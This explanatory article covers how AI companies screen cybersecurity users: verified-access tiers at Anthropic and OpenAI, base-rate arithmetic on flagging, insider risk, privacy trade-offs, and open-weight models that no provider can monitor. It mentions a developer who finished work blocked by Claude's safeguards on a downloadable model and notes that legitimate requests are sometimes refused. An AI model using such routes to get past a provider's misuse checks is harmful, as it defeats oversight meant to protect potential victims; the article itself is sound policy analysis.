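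Intent would settle many of these cases if users stated it. Someone who asks for help extorting a particular hospital reveals far more than someone who asks how encryption works. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent, even from verified professionals. Such statements can mislead, as when a novelist writes a villain's threats or a trainer writes fake phishing emails for staff to practise on. Not stating a purpose is weak evidence either way, because people with ordinary jobs rarely explain themselves to a chatbot.

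Guru and colleagues don't report how often their judgements of intent are right. OpenAI prohibits dual-use work (work that can serve both attack and defence) if it is malicious, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds that authorisation. Authorisation is easier to check than intent because a system's owner can confirm it.

Patterns across sessions can reveal a plan that no single request does. Over a month, someone might study an organisation, build a tool and then collect data from that organisation's network. If three requests are each ten times as common among dangerous users as among other users, and occur independently within each group, together they raise the chance that a user is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. But a penetration tester might make all three requests in one afternoon because they belong to the same job. A company that treated them as independent evidence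 would greatly overestimate the chance that the tester is dangerous.

Anthropic is developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous action. The main evidence for this approach is one espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed to China. Companies also use autonomous agents to test their own defences, so autonomous action alone doesn't show that a user is dangerous.

Verifying who users are can remove some of the wrongful flags. Suppose 60% of the 9,999 harmless people flagged in the example are security professionals, and the company verifies them and stops flagging them. About 4,000 wrongful flags remain, and the share of flags that are right rises from 0.9% to 2.2%.

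### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their safeguards for security professionals they have verified. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI's program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief later reported that OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

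| Tier | Who can apply | What the company asks for | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, a description of the work, secure accounts | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of professional testing, and background checks by the employer | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development |
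| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review together with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity or a review of the organisation | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | A review of the organisation and its intended work | Fewer refusals on newer models, and access to specialised ones |

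To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, a company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team also needs certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work.

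According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI uses the identity company Persona to check individuals' government IDs and looks at other signals, such as the health of their devices. It also requires a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over a verified account.

Approved users still face restrictions. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working). Its safeguards for biology also stay in place. Both companies warn that legitimate requests may still be refused.

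The results reported so far cover flaws found, not misuse prevented. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic programme for organisations that secure critical software. The programme's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 flaws have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey.

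Vetted defenders evidently made good use of their access. But the figures do not show how many of these flaws they would have found with ordinary models, or whether vetting keeps dangerous people out.

Complaints about OpenAI's programme often concern verification. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a previously approved user says they lost access in July because their account was no longer on an eligible paid plan, and then got stuck trying to verify again. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. It also admits that an error in its own process caused it to remove access from some individual accounts, whose owners had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

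Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, and van de Meer describes completing the process on the day of the interruption. Red Team reviews currently take longer than the two-week target because demand is high.

### Do credentials show intent or only occupation?

Most documents that applicants submit show what they do for a living. A passport shows who someone is, and a certificate shows that its holder once passed an exam. An honest tester and one who plans to sell access to a client's network could submit identical ones.

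Analysts used to treat skill as a sign that an attacker was dangerous, and Anthropic now treats it as a sign that an applicant is legitimate. These two uses can be compatible because most people with advanced security skills use them legally, even if most serious attackers also had such skills. But AI could make skill less useful as a sign of legitimacy too. A security firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a recent credit for a published vulnerability, and at curl such a credit is no longer good evidence that the finder is skilled.

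Some credentials reveal something about a person's conduct. For example, a researcher who has privately reported security flaws for years has, at least some of the time, chosen not to sell them.

Verification may also signal intent. An honest researcher who hands over a passport gives up a little time and privacy. Someone planning extortion takes a much bigger risk, because the passport ties the account to a name that investigators can trace. People with bad intentions should therefore apply less often, as long as the documents belong to the applicant. Nobody has published how large this effect is, and the North Korean IT workers have passed identity checks under other people's names.

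A real occupation doesn't rule out misuse either. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company has cut off researchers whose work it considered suspicious. Outsiders would find such cases hard to judge, because legitimate research on a dangerous subject may look much the same as misuse.

### Privacy, independent researchers and insiders

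Users who join Anthropic's programme normally have to let the company keep their data so it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as specialists accepting closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. KIberblick notes that the trade is especially awkward in security work because the stored conversations may describe unfixed flaws in the user's own products.

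Anthropic can reply that it is giving these users dangerous capabilities and needs a way to detect abuse. It lets organisations with an existing exemption use the programme without data retention, and plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control. These options weaken the objection for large companies but do not help an independent researcher.

Monitoring also affects people who never apply to such a programme. In the example, the company would have to examine the conversations of 9,999 harmless users to find 90 dangerous ones. Software could do a second check before any person reads them, but it would also make mistakes.

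Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. At Anthropic, that tier still includes Mythos, its most capable family of models for cybersecurity, and covers bug bounty work. At OpenAI, individuals in the Blue tier get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but face the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. They also need a paid plan, and OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region.

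The companies have some reason to treat organisations differently, since an organisation has staff who might notice a colleague's misuse and a business to lose, while an individual can disappear more easily. But much of the reporting that projects like curl depend on comes from individuals, some of whom have longer records than a newly registered firm. The companies could compromise by giving an individual Red Team access for a single project after the system's owner confirms permission.

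Vetting also has to deal with insiders, who pass the checks and then abuse their access. Suppose 20,000 harmless professionals join a programme, all 100 dangerous users apply, and vetting rejects 95 of them. About 1 in 4,000 members is then dangerous, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the company's users overall. Even with good vetting, members can be more dangerous on average than users overall, because dangerous people are especially keen to get in. If the fear of being identified deters 80 of the dangerous users from applying and vetting rejects 19 of the remaining 20, only about 1 in 20,000 members is dangerous.

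Anthropic's higher tiers therefore restrict who can use an approved account. Organisations can add only people from the team named in the application, and must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices. The Defense tier is looser, with no default limit on the number of users, and some plans give everyone in the organisation access.

A background check can reveal past offences but not future plans. The army researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have had excellent credentials for such a programme. A company has to look at what people do after approval to catch insiders, so the data retention that privacy critics object to is also one of the main protections against them.

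### Models that no provider monitors

None of these checks works if people run a model on their own computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. A company that hosts the model could still monitor its own customers.

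This privacy also benefits defenders. The developer whom Claude's safeguards interrupted finished the work with an EU-hosted copy of GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In the latest estimate for cybersecurity, from October 2026, the best downloadable model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. On an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the estimate is rough.

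In July, AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was as good at cybersecurity as a closed model from February. These estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened since July. The lag in general ability may be shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a lag of 93 days for the best downloadable model on 3 December.

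AI models differ in their safeguards as well as their ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself and that Z.ai released it without meaningful protection against misuse. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores also place the model close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April.

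Downloadable models make dangerous users harder to find, even for companies that monitor carefully. If 60 of the 100 dangerous users in the example switch to a downloadable model, the company's check catches 36 of the remaining 40. It still wrongly flags 9,999 harmless users, so the share of flagged users who are dangerous falls from 0.9% to 0.4%. Harmless users lose as much privacy as before, but the check catches fewer than half as many dangerous users.

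Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can still limit these capabilities to well-intentioned people. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the resulting danger has been exaggerated, arguing that a downloadable Mythos in April would have accelerated attacks without causing a disaster, and that a working exploit is only one step towards real harm. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it.

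Verified access can still give defenders a head start. A six-month lag would be about four times the 43 days the median organisation in Verizon's data took to fully fix a critical vulnerability. But someone has to write a fix before organisations can install it, and curl's maintainers were already close to their limit.
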